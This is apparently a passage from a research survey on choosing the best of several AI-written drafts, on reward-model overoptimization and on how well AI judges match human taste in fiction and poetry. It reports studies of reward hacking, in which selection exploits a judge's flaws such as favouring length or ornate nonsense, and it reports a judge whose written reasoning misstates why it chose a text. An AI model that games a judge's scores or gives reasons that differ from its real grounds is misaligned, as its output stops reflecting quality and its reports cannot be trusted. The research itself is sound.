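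The formula does much worse on the LitBench experiment. LitBench's reward model matched Reddit votes on 78% of held-out pairs, which gives an $r$ of about 0.77. If that had carried over to stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, readers would have preferred the highest-ranked of 64 stories to the lowest-ranked nearly every time. They preferred it only 56.4% of the time, which corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.05 and a pairwise accuracy of 51.5%. A judge's accuracy on one set of pairs can therefore be a very poor guide to how well it selects among one model's drafts.

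### Better judges and more varied drafts

Besides writing more drafts, a writer can increase the gain by using a better judge, which raises $r$, or by producing more varied drafts, which raises $s$. If the drafts are all alike, choosing among them gains little, even with a perfect judge.

Variety matters even more than the formula suggests, because similar drafts are also harder to rank. Suppose that a judge's score is the true quality plus a random error with standard deviation $t$. Then

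$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + t^2}}$$

If the drafts become half as varied and the judge's errors stay the same size, the 66% judge's $r$ falls from 0.48 to 0.27. With twenty drafts, the gain then drops by almost three quarters, from $0.90s$ to $0.25s$, where $s$ keeps its original value. A lack of variety may partly explain what went wrong in the LitBench experiment.

A user can get more varied drafts by asking for a different narrator each time, or by letting the model choose unlikely words more often. Either could lower the average quality. With the 66% judge and twenty drafts, a 10% increase in variety adds about 0.16s to the gain from selection, so the change is worthwhile if it lowers the average quality by less than that.

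Disagreement among readers also limits $r$. In the psychological-depth study, two readers chose the same story only 51.9% of the time, which implies a correlation of about 0.06 between their tastes. A judge that perfectly captured the taste they share would have a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.06}$, or about 0.24, with any one of them. Its choice from twenty drafts would gain 0.46s for that reader instead of 1.87s. To do better, the judge would have to learn the individual reader's taste.

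### How far selection can change what a model writes

Best-of-N can only choose among texts that the model already produces, and it can make a text at most N times as likely. If a brilliant ending turns up in one draft out of 10,000, choosing from 20 drafts raises its chance to at most one in 500.

Researchers measure the overall change with the KL divergence. For each text that selection might return, they take the logarithm of how much likelier selection has made it, and then average over those texts. A draft that outscores a fraction $u$ of the model's drafts becomes $N u^{N-1}$ times as likely, and averaging the logarithm of this gives

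$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

where log is the natural logarithm. The value is 2.05 for 20 drafts, 3.62 for 100 and 10.0 for 60,000.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that gives one of two answers with equal probability. Selection can at most double the chance of the better answer, however many samples the model draws. The divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as the number of samples increases.

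The formula should be nearly exact for whole stories, since a model almost never writes the same 750 words twice. But twenty stories that differ only in their wording count as twenty different texts, so a large divergence does not mean a reader would notice any change.

The divergence also limits the gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show that if quality is normally distributed, no selection method with a divergence of $K$ can gain more than $s\sqrt{2K}$. For best-of-N with twenty drafts, the limit is 2.02s. With a perfect judge it gains 1.87s, so another method with the same divergence could gain at most 0.15s more.

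### When more drafts make the result worse

Extra drafts can do harm in practice, even though the gain formula implies that they always help a little as long as $r$ is above zero. Researchers call this harm overoptimization, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first systematic study of it.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, who would have cost too much, and treated its scores as true quality. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on the large model's preferences. Each small model then picked the answer it rated highest out of N answers to general instructions, and the large model scored that answer. As N increased, the large model's scores rose at first and then fell, while the small model's own scores kept rising.

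The results fit a simple curve. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the change in true quality is

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how quickly selection improves the answers at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly it worsens them later. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted their results for up to 60,000. Quality declines slowly as N grows past the peak. If quality peaked at 20 drafts, for example, the gain would not disappear completely until nearly 10,000.

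Random errors in the scores can't explain the decline, but they usually make the highest-scoring draft look better than it is. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this milder problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. If the score is quality plus random error, only a share $r^2$ of the top draft's lead over the average draft reflects better quality, or about 23% for the 66% judge. The top draft is still better than average, and a larger pool still helps.

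Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may learn to give higher scores for length itself. Selection will then favour answers so long that the extra length no longer helps.

Suppose one fiction draft in a hundred mixes very short and very long sentences so badly that it is 2s worse than an ordinary draft, and the judge always ranks such a draft first. StoryReward, the reward model for whole stories, showed a milder preference of this kind. The chance of getting at least one such draft is 18% in a pool of 20 and 63% in a pool of 100. If the judge is 66% accurate on all other drafts, the expected gain peaks at 0.48s with about 9 drafts and falls to 0.37s with 20. With 100, the chosen draft is on average about 0.8s worse than an ordinary one.

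This flaw would barely show up in a standard accuracy test. Only about 2% of random pairs include one of the bad drafts, so the judge's pairwise accuracy would fall from 66% to about 65%. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) similarly note that rare misleading features tend to appear only when N is large. Evaluators therefore need to compare the judge's choices from pools of different sizes, not just test it on pairs.

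Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse the same trade-off without assuming normal distributions. In simplified form, they show that the chosen answer falls short of a very good one by at most roughly

$$\frac{A}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the typical size of the judge's errors and $A$ is larger when the model rarely produces good answers. The first term shrinks as the pool grows and becomes more likely to contain something good. The second grows because a larger pool gives the judge more chances to make a serious mistake. This is a worst-case limit, and many judges will do better, but Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the loss really does grow like $\sqrt{N}$. The N that minimizes the sum is proportional to $(A/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, so a judge with errors half as large can safely choose from about 60% more drafts.

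They also propose a more cautious method that chooses partly at random among the high-scoring drafts instead of always taking the top one. Its guarantee does not get worse as N grows.

Khalaf and colleagues state that as N grows in best-of-N, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. If so, a researcher who finds that readers prefer the best of 16 drafts both to a single draft and to the best of 32 doesn't need to test larger pools, because quality won't rise again. The theorem seems too general as stated, though. If drafts get better, then worse, then better again as their scores rise, the quality of the chosen draft can also change direction twice as N grows.

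More training data for the judge helps, but with diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and measured the highest true quality each could reach when selecting from up to 8,192 answers. This peak rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. The pattern held even when about a third of the training labels were wrong, but those errors were random, so they averaged out with more data. Fiction readers often disagree, and a lasting difference in taste between two groups of them would not average out in this way.

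The kind of data also matters. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. WQRM worked with only 1,000 pairs, perhaps because its pairs came from edits, which are precise evidence. Gao and colleagues also found that the larger of two writing models gained less from selection than the smaller one. If that applies to fiction, best-of-N may improve current models' writing less than it improved GPT-4o's.

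None of these experiments tested fiction or poetry specifically. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues used an AI model's score as a proxy for true quality. Huang and colleagues also found that best-of-N improved results at first and then made them worse, but they tested it on mathematics problems, where an answer is either right or wrong.

### A test on personalized text

A September 2026 study, *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, comes closer to creative writing. Ma, Zhang and Zhao had a small model write headlines, paper titles, tweets, long answers to questions and explanations of product recommendations, each for a particular user. They scored every draft by ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the draft's wording appears in the same order in the user's own text, so a beautifully written draft in different words would score badly.

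They compared four general reward models with an oracle that always picks the draft with the highest ROUGE-L score. As N rose from 1 to 64, the oracle's choices kept improving on all nine datasets, while the reward models' choices stayed about the same or got worse on most. At N = 64, the best of the four reward models achieved 2% to 8% of the oracle's gain on headlines, titles and tweets, and 6% to 23% on recommendations. On long answers it achieved between −5% and 0%, so its choice was no better than a single draft.

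These percentages are estimates of $r$, because the oracle gains $s \times m(N)$ and another judge gains $r \times s \times m(N)$. The reward models behaved like judges with pairwise accuracies of about 48% to 57%, which correspond to an $r$ close to zero. The formula then gives an almost flat curve, which is mostly what Ma and colleagues found.

The results for long answers do not look like overoptimization, because there was no initial rise. The formula gives the same pattern if $r$ is zero or slightly negative. The reward models may have preferred answers that were better in general but less like the user's own.

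A specialized judge did much better with the same drafts, so the improvement came entirely from a higher $r$. Ma and colleagues trained small scoring models on drafts labelled with their ROUGE-L scores. One with 30 million parameters captured between 12% and 66% of the oracle's gain, depending on the dataset. A general reward model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same kind of data, captured between 22% and 70%.

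On headlines, titles and tweets, the specialized judge's picks stopped improving at about 16 to 32 drafts. Ma and colleagues suggest that such short texts differ too little for a larger pool to help. However, the oracle's picks were still improving at 64 drafts, so the judge's errors probably contributed to the plateau too.

It would be much harder to train a judge of fiction this way, because only readers can say which of 64 stories is best, while a program can compute ROUGE-L for any number of drafts. Even for word overlap, the choice of measure makes a large difference. Ma and colleagues found that ROUGE-L and BLEU, another measure of shared wording, gave the same draft the top score in only 12% to 37% of pools.

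## AI judges tested against human preferences

A user's gain from choosing among drafts depends heavily on how often the judge agrees with readers. Three benchmarks measure that agreement for creative writing. In each, a judge sees two texts written for the same prompt and must pick the one people preferred.

Chakrabarty and colleagues built the Writing Quality Benchmark from five earlier collections. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, which leaves out texts with obvious errors. LitBench, by Fein and colleagues, consists of stories from a Reddit writing forum.

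| Benchmark | Test pairs | Who wrote the texts | Whose preference counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Quality Benchmark | 4,729 | AI models and people, in every combination | Experts in four collections, an online crowd in the fifth |
| WritingPreferenceBench | 1,200 English, 600 Chinese | AI models only | 11 annotators with eight hours of training |
| LitBench | 2,480 | People only | Reddit users, through upvotes |

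### Judges that do worse than guessing

The next table gives some results from the Writing Quality Benchmark as pairwise accuracy in percent. DeepSeek-R1, o1 and o3 are reasoning models. WQRM is the reward model that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained on professional edits. One version of GPT-4o was given five sample judgments first.

| Judge | Synthetic Mirror (human against AI) | LAMP (AI drafts and edited versions) | Art or Artifice (long stories) | Style Mimic (human against human) | LM Arena (AI against AI, crowd votes) | Overall |
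|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 37.8 | 56.2 | 47.7 | 55.4 | 40.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.5 | 39.2 | 54.9 | 47.3 | 57.0 | 46.0 |
| o1 | 25.8 | 39.8 | 67.4 | 68.7 | 56.7 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o with five examples | 39.5 | 40.3 | 68.8 | 67.3 | 55.5 | 54.3 |
| o3 | 67.7 | 41.4 | 85.4 | 67.5 | 59.6 | 64.3 |
| WQRM | 99.8 | 72.6 | 80.6 | 67.3 | 51.0 | 74.3 |

GPT-4o's score of 40.9% is worse than guessing, so it chose the text people had rejected more often than the text they preferred. Most of the shortfall comes from the Synthetic Mirror collection. The preferred text there seems always to be the human one, since Pangram, a program that detects AI writing and does not assess quality, scores 100% on it. GPT-4o therefore chose the AI text in 92.5% of the pairs, which suggests it could tell the two kinds of text apart.

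In one example from Chakrabarty and colleagues, an AI judge compared a paragraph by Annie Ernaux, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature, with an AI version of the same scene. The scene is a dinner in a mirrored restaurant where the staff look down on the narrator's table. In the AI version, the narrator says this was "the precise moment when social class became visible to me". The judge chose that version, praised its emotional depth, and called Ernaux's description literal. Professional editors had listed unnecessary exposition among the typical faults of AI prose, so the judge was probably rewarding a sentence they would have cut.

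Chakrabarty and colleagues connect the pattern to earlier evidence that models favour their own writing. The preference isn't fixed, however. Giving GPT-4o five examples raised its score on Synthetic Mirror from 7.5% to 39.5%, and o3 chose the human text about two thirds of the time without any examples.

The overall score is the plain average of the five columns, so a single extreme result can change it a lot. Without Synthetic Mirror, GPT-4o averages 49.3%, o3 63.5% and WQRM 67.9%. WQRM also had an advantage on LAMP because it had trained on other paragraphs from that collection. On the remaining three collections, o3 averages 70.8% and WQRM 66.3%. WQRM's 10-point overall lead over o3 comes entirely from picking human over AI writing and from material similar to its training data.

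The LAMP results suggest that a bias towards AI prose can harm best-of-N selection even though every draft comes from a model. The LAMP pairs mostly involve an AI paragraph and edited versions of it, and every untrained judge in the table scored between 37% and 42%. Under the formula that converts pairwise accuracy into expected gain, a judge with 37.8% accuracy would choose a draft 0.7 standard deviations worse than average from a pool of twenty. The loss in practice could be smaller, because independent drafts differ in more ways than an original and its edits do. But a user who asks GPT-4o to pick the best of twenty drafts could still get a worse one than if they picked at random.

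### The effect of knowing who wrote a text

An AI judge that prefers AI prose may switch to the human text when labels show who wrote each one. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, had 556 people and 13 AI models evaluate passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* and GPT-4's versions of them. Both groups favoured text labelled as written by a person, and the effect was stronger in the models.

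A work's reputation may influence an AI judge in the same way as a label. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *SAGE*, used an AI judge to score 50 canonical stories, 30 pulp stories and 20 stories by language models for cultural, emotional and philosophical depth. The canonical stories scored highest and the AI stories lowest, which appears to be the opposite of GPT-4o's preference in the Ernaux example. But the judge gave almost the same scores when it worked from a story's title and reputation as when it worked from the text, so it may have been drawing on what critics had already written. Wang and Zhou collected no human ratings for comparison.

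*What is Good?* (Moëll, 2026) found more direct signs of recognition in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The model sorted 30 texts into six levels, from literary classics to anonymous forum posts, and got 24 right. It named the author or the work for six texts, all of them among the ten in the top two levels. The four literary passages it recognized averaged 9.5 out of 10, while the one it did not recognize, from James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*, scored 8.

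With so few texts, the difference could be chance. Reputation can't be the whole explanation, because the scores of well-known passages fell by 5.6 points when Moëll deliberately spoiled their structure, voice and imagery all at once.

### Pairs without obvious errors

A judge can often pick the better of two texts without any taste, because the worse one contains an obvious error. Reward models score 95% on RewardBench, a general test that emphasizes unsafe answers, factual errors and failure to follow instructions.

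Ying and colleagues wanted to compare pairs of texts where such errors would not determine which one people preferred. They had 20 models each write five responses to every prompt, with prompts from 51 categories including fiction, poetry, advertising and meeting minutes. They then removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or clear departures from the prompt. Annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair qualified if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart.

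Four standard reward models, which give a score without written reasoning, averaged 52.7% accuracy on these pairs. The earlier estimates of best-of-N used the same accuracy for the weaker judge, whose choice from twenty drafts gains only 0.16 standard deviations. Fourteen AI judges did little better, averaging 53.9%.

Disagreement among readers is unlikely to explain such low scores. In English, the annotators gave the preferred texts an average of 2.9 out of 3 and the rejected ones 1.6, so they usually saw a clear difference that the AI judges missed.

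Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly learn to detect errors rather than recognize good writing. This is plausible, but the fall from 95% to 52.7% is weaker evidence than it appears, because the two figures come from different tests and nobody measured the same pairs before and after the matching. One of the four reward models, AceMath-7B, is a mathematics model, so its low score on fiction is unsurprising. Two of the four also have identical English scores in all eight genres, almost certainly because of a copying error. A third, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 62.6% in English, which is well above chance with 1,200 pairs.

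The texts were also only loosely matched for length. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians were closer, at 962 and 792. A judge biased toward longer texts might have scored slightly higher as a result.

Ying and colleagues also stress how much each judge's accuracy varied by genre. AceMath-7B, for example, scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. But most of the Chinese poetry percentages are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the set had only 11 pairs and that AceMath-7B judged two of them correctly. With so few pairs, chance alone can easily produce differences that large. The results for English scripts are more convincing, since thirteen of the fourteen AI judges scored below 50%. That set is also small, apparently 23 pairs, but so many judges making similar mistakes suggests a shared bias.

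### Stories that Reddit users preferred

LitBench is the easiest of the three benchmarks for AI judges. The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the Reddit votes on 73% of pairs, and GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini scored 70% or 71%. Fein and colleagues trained two kinds of judge on 43,827 other pairs. One gives each story a score, the other reads both stories and answers "A" or "B", and both reached 78%.

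Upvotes depend on more than quality, so Fein and colleagues restricted which pairs of stories they used. Both stories needed at least ten upvotes, and the winner's lead had to be at least 25%. The winner also had to be newer, so that it could not have won just by being online longer. Winners were longer than losers in 65% of the initial pairs, so the team removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. Small judges trained on much larger sets without all of these controls levelled off at 65% to 70% accuracy, so selecting pairs carefully helped more than adding more pairs.

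Fein and colleagues also helped the untrained judges by writing six prompts and using the one that worked best for each family of models. Three of the six asked the judge to predict which story would get more upvotes on Reddit, which is a different task from choosing the better story. A model might predict more upvotes for a story with a surprise ending without rating the ending as a literary merit.

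People wrote all the stories in LitBench, so a judge's preference for AI prose can't cause errors there. This may be one reason scores are higher than on the other two benchmarks. Results from the Writing Quality Benchmark give this idea some support. o1, o3 and GPT-4o with examples all scored about 68% on Style Mimic, the only collection in that benchmark where people wrote both texts in each pair, but about 40% on LAMP.

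Fein and colleagues' trained judge shows the same pattern. On the Writing Quality Benchmark, it scored 66.8% on Style Mimic, almost the same as WQRM, and between 47% and 54% on the other four collections. Training on human stories seems to have helped it judge human stories from another source, but not AI texts. This fits its disappointing result when it ranked AI stories for human readers, so anyone choosing among AI drafts needs a judge that has been shown to work on them.

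### Does reasoning make a better judge?

The benchmarks give conflicting answers. The table shows the four comparisons that come closest to testing the question.

| Judges compared | Benchmark | Without long reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Writing Quality Benchmark | 40.9% | 51.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | LitBench | 70.0% | 71.0% |
| Two versions of a trained judge | LitBench | 78% | 72% |
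| Averages of four standard and three reasoning reward models | WritingPreferenceBench, English | 52.3% | 67.0% |

On the Writing Quality Benchmark, o1 beat GPT-4o on all five collections. Chakrabarty and colleagues say that o1 and R1 do not significantly outperform models that don't reason, which seems to understate o1's results. But o1 and GPT-4o also differ in their training, and GPT-4o did slightly better than o1 when given five examples. Some of the apparent benefit of reasoning may therefore be a better grasp of what the experts were looking for.

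DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are a closer match because they share a base model. R1's one-point lead on LitBench could be due to chance. Fein and colleagues asked every untrained judge to explain its choice before giving a verdict, so V3 did some reasoning too. The comparison therefore suggests that long reasoning adds little to short reasoning, but it doesn't show whether short reasoning helps.

Ying and colleagues found no relationship between reasoning ability and accuracy among their fourteen AI judges (a correlation of 0.08). This result is hard to interpret because they count DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini as standard models, though both reason before they answer. OpenAI's o3, the best untrained AI judge on the Writing Quality Benchmark, scored 48.1% here in English at high effort and 42.0% in Chinese. Doubao-1.5-Pro, which does not reason at length, scored 68.7% in English. Any benefit o3 gets from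 reasoning on the Writing Quality Benchmark does not carry over to this set of preferences.

The abstract of *Beyond Correctness* gives the accuracy of reward models that reason before they score as 81.8%. That is the English result of the best of three such models, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 73.3% in Chinese. The other two scored 62.5% and 56.8% in English, and the better of them did no better than RM-Mistral-7B, which gives a score directly. One of these two is also the same size as RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. Since all three write out their reasoning, something else must account for most of the 25-point gap between the best and the worst.

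The best model was correct on about 90% of the English fiction pairs, far more than any AI judge. But Ying and colleagues did not test a version with the same training and no reasoning, so we can't tell how much the reasoning contributed.

Fein and colleagues trained one version of their judge to answer only "A" or "B" and another to write an explanation first. Accuracy was 78% without the explanation and 72% with it. They suggest that step-by-step reasoning adds noise to a judgment about stories. A simpler explanation is that the second version learned its reasoning from a weaker judge. GPT-4.1 wrote the sample explanations, and it agrees with the Reddit votes only 70% of the time, so a model that learned to imitate its arguments might end up with similar accuracy.

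In *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts*, Liu, Bahja and Lee (2026) found a similar loss with a different cause. They trained three small models to review stories of 4,000 to 8,000 words on 14 criteria, with and without reasoning in the training examples. The versions trained without reasoning came closer to the target scores and almost always finished the review, while those trained with it completed only 86% to 91% of their reviews. In most of the failures, the model got stuck repeating itself while reasoning.

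This is a real practical problem, but it is weak evidence about literary judgment. The target scores came from other AI models, which were not very reliable. Liu, Bahja and Lee dropped one of the three AI reviewers because it gave 10 out of 10 in 93% of cases, and the remaining two agreed only weakly with each other. A model could imitate such scores well without getting any closer to what readers prefer.

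Differences in training may partly reconcile these results. Fein and colleagues' judges were trained on more than 40,000 pairs of the same kind as those in the test, enough to learn directly what the forum's users preferred, so imitated reasoning could only hurt. The reward models on WritingPreferenceBench were not trained on its pairs, so reasoning had more room to help. Even there, only one of three reasoning models did very well. On present evidence, the data a judge learns from matters more than whether it reasons, and a user who switches on thinking in a general model has no good reason to expect it to choose better drafts.

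Written reasoning can also misrepresent why a judge chose a text. DeepSeek-R1 praised the vocabulary of famous passages, but when Moëll replaced it with simpler words, the scores fell by only 0.4 points on average. Damaging the structure lowered them by 2.8 points. R1 also wrote 25% more reasoning when it put a text at the wrong level than when it chose the right one. This hints that the longer reasoning reflected difficulty more than it helped R1 overcome it, but R1 gave only six wrong answers.

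### Unusual phrases and ornate nonsense

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied single phrases instead of whole stories to find out what judges notice in a text. They paid 26 professional writers to read short passages closely, some from fiction in *The New Yorker* and some by language models. The writers made 8,618 judgments about whether phrases made sense by themselves, whether they fitted their context, and whether they were original. They marked a GPT-5 phrase in which someone prays in "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" as not fitting its context.

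Five models, OpenAI's GPT-5 along with two versions of Claude (4.1 and 4.5) and two of Gemini (2.5 Pro and 3 Pro), then tried to find the phrases that the writers had marked. Saakyan and colleagues scored them with F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of a model's picks that a writer had also marked, with recall $R$, the share of the writers' marks that the model found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

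GPT-5 scored about 41 out of 100 at finding phrases the writers had marked as original, compared with 10 for random picks. It scored about 14 at finding phrases they had marked as not fitting, compared with 2 for random picks. The other models scored similarly. The writers marked only 7% to 8% of phrases in either way, and a perfect score would require a model to match every writer's personal taste, so part of the shortfall reflects disagreement among the writers.

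All five of these are reasoning models, and they did better than models that Saakyan and colleagues had fine-tuned on the writers' judgments. This is some evidence for general reasoning models, since one of the fine-tuned models was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. But no model was tested with reasoning switched off, and the fine-tuning used only about 60 passages.

The number of original phrases that GPT-5 found in a text also helped predict which of two texts expert writers preferred, but the number of badly fitting phrases did not. WQRM did better, as its scores tended to be higher for passages with more original phrases and for passages with fewer badly fitting ones.

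A judge that detects originality much more reliably than failure might overrate strange language. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (The Star, 2026) describes tests in which Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich found this tendency in OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Heilig began with three plain sentences about a man, some rain and a surveillance camera, then added bodily references, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon in later versions until almost no meaning remained. The models rated the literary quality of each version out of 10.

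The models consistently rated the nonsense higher than plainer text, even with reasoning switched on. One extreme sentence that scored well contains the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". When Heilig inserted nonsense into arguments, it sometimes raised the models' ratings of them and sometimes lowered them.

Earlier models showed the same weakness. In *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and other models to rate how profound mundane, motivational and pseudo-profound statements were, and the models overrated the pseudo-profound ones. OpenAI's models still seem to have this problem after three years of progress and the addition of reasoning.

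This kind of flaw makes a larger pool of drafts dangerous. Training on such a judge's scores could do more damage, because the model would learn to write the way the judge prefers every time. Heilig found signs that the preference can pass from one model to the next when models judge each other's work.

Heilig tested one company's models on short isolated texts, and a judge might be less tolerant of nonsense in the middle of a coherent story. People may share this tolerance of nonsense. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge who was not involved in the research, told the AFP news agency that it was not clear humans are so different. Heilig noticed that newer models had begun to call some of the test phrases a "literary experiment", which suggests that OpenAI had trained them to recognize the published examples, so future tests will need new sentences.

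GPT-5.4, from March 2026, seems to be the newest model compared with human readers as a judge of fiction or poetry. No published study appears to test the leading models of late 2026. o3 scored nearly 13 points higher than o1 on the Writing Quality Benchmark, so current models could be much better judges than the ones in these studies, although Heilig's results are a reason not to assume so.

### Judging poems

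AI judges have done best on poetry. In *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025) used 90 poems in three groups of 30. The "good" poems came from *Poetry*, a leading American magazine, and the "medium" ones from magazines that paid 5 to 10 dollars per poem. The "bad" ones came from a beginners' section of an online forum, where they had received no positive feedback. No expert panel rated the poems for the study, so the only expert opinion behind the labels comes from the magazines' editors.

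In an earlier study of the same poems, non-expert judges tended to rank them in reverse order. Their quality ratings had a rank correlation of −0.33 with the three groups, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. When Sawicki and colleagues had AI models rank the poems in sets of 15 and averaged the results over 100 sets, Claude 3 Opus reached 0.87 and GPT-4o reached 0.82. Neither model uses long reasoning, so a good score on this task does not require it.

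The models may have had an unfair advantage. They had to list each poem by its file name, and the sample entries in the instructions consist of a poet's name and a title. If the files had such names, the models could have recognized published poets, and a judge that favours famous writers would then do well without assessing the poems themselves. The poems from *Poetry* could also have been in the models' training data.

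A second test seems to avoid the first of these problems, because each model saw one poem at a time and assigned it to a group. Claude was right for 60% of the poems and GPT-4o for 52%, compared with 33% for guessing. The correlations were 0.57 and 0.62, still far higher than the human judges'.

Most of Claude's success came from the easiest distinction, between magazine poems and the bad poems from the forum. In the ranked sets of 15, it placed the good poems fourth on average, the medium ones seventh and the bad ones thirteenth. It was much worse at separating poems in a leading magazine from those in a minor one. Choosing among sixteen sonnets by the same model is harder than either task, because the sonnets will probably be much closer in quality.

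Some evidence from AI poems is also encouraging. The fourteen AI judges tested on WritingPreferenceBench agreed with the human preference on an average of 65% of the English poetry pairs, compared with 55% across all the English genres. The benchmark seems to have only 25 English poetry pairs, so the difference could be due to chance.

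## Expert readers and lay readers prefer different texts

The judges in the experiments so far have ranged from visitors to a website to graduates of writing programmes. If these groups want different things from a story, a method can succeed with one and fail with the other. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) tested this by showing the same pairs of texts to experts and lay readers. The experts strongly preferred trained writers' work to that of ordinary models, while lay readers slightly preferred the models' work. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on the complete works of the author it was imitating, both groups preferred the model's work.

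### Imitating fifty authors

The 28 writers in the experiment were nearly all students or graduates of leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes. They imitated 50 acclaimed authors, including Kazuo Ishiguro, Annie Ernaux and Cormac McCarthy. For each task, a writer received twenty excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of another passage. They then wrote a version of that passage in 200 to 450 words, with no time limit, for 75 dollars. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 texts.

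GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material and wrote one version per author. None is a reasoning model, and nobody sampled several drafts to keep the best, so the experiment involves neither extended reasoning nor best-of-N selection.

For the second part, the researchers bought the books of 30 of the authors, all living, and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described the content of each passage, and the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to write the passages from these descriptions. They left the passage that the model would later imitate out of the training data, but apparently not the rest of the same book. The model could therefore learn far more about the characters and setting than twenty excerpts would show.

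The 28 writers also served as the expert judges, but never judged their own work. The lay judges were 131 college-educated people recruited online. None of the judges knew which texts came from a model. For each pair, three experts and five lay readers chose the better-written text, and the majority decided. In a separate task, they saw the author's original passage and chose the imitation closer to it in style. No pair included an original, because readers might have recognized it, so a win for the model means that it beat a trained writer's imitation of Ishiguro, not Ishiguro's own writing.

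A companion paper by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, raises the number of lay readers to 516 and analyses 10,920 individual judgments instead of majorities. It gives the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If $p$ is the share of judgments that favour the AI text, the published ratios appear to compare the odds of choosing the AI text with the odds of choosing the human one:

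$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

The win probabilities published for the fine-tuned models fit this formula. Under it, an odds ratio of 0.13 means that experts chose the AI text 27% of the time. They therefore preferred human writing by less than three to one, whereas the paper describes the preference as roughly eightfold.

The table gives the share of verdicts that favoured the AI text. The individual figures for prompting are calculated from the odds ratios using this formula.

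| Readers and question | Prompting, majority | Prompting, individual | Fine-tuning, majority | Fine-tuning, individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, writing quality | 17% | 27% | 62% | 58% |
| Experts, closeness of style | 28% | 29% | 81% | 74% |
| Lay readers, writing quality | 56% | 57% | 69% | 70% |
| Lay readers, closeness of style | 47% | 51% | 80% | 80% |

The best-known figure is that a majority of experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of cases. Majority voting makes a moderate preference look stronger, and individual experts chose the human text about 73% of the time. Their later preference for the fine-tuned model was also modest, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 63%, so they found its prose at least as good as a trained writer's and probably a little better.

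With prompting alone, lay readers in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* chose AI writing in 56% of 150 pairs, a lead that chance could easily produce, although the abstract states that they consistently preferred it. The companion paper, which had a larger group of lay readers, found a clear preference for AI writing on quality, at 57%, but none on style until after fine-tuning.

### What the experts objected to

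Pangram, which detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted texts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted texts, experts were less likely to choose those with higher detection scores, while lay readers' choices were much less related to the scores. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that the density of clichés explains about 16% of the link between detection and expert preference, and that three measured features together explain about 25%, which leaves most of the link unexplained.

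The judges also explained their choices in writing. Lay readers often praised a text for flowing well or being easy to follow. One asked why the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long", although long sentences are a hallmark of his style. Experts wrote more and commented more often on the narrator's perspective, the imagery and the rhythm of sentences. Two experts independently criticized the same imitation of Ernaux for explaining too much. An AI judge had praised a similar fault in another version of Ernaux.

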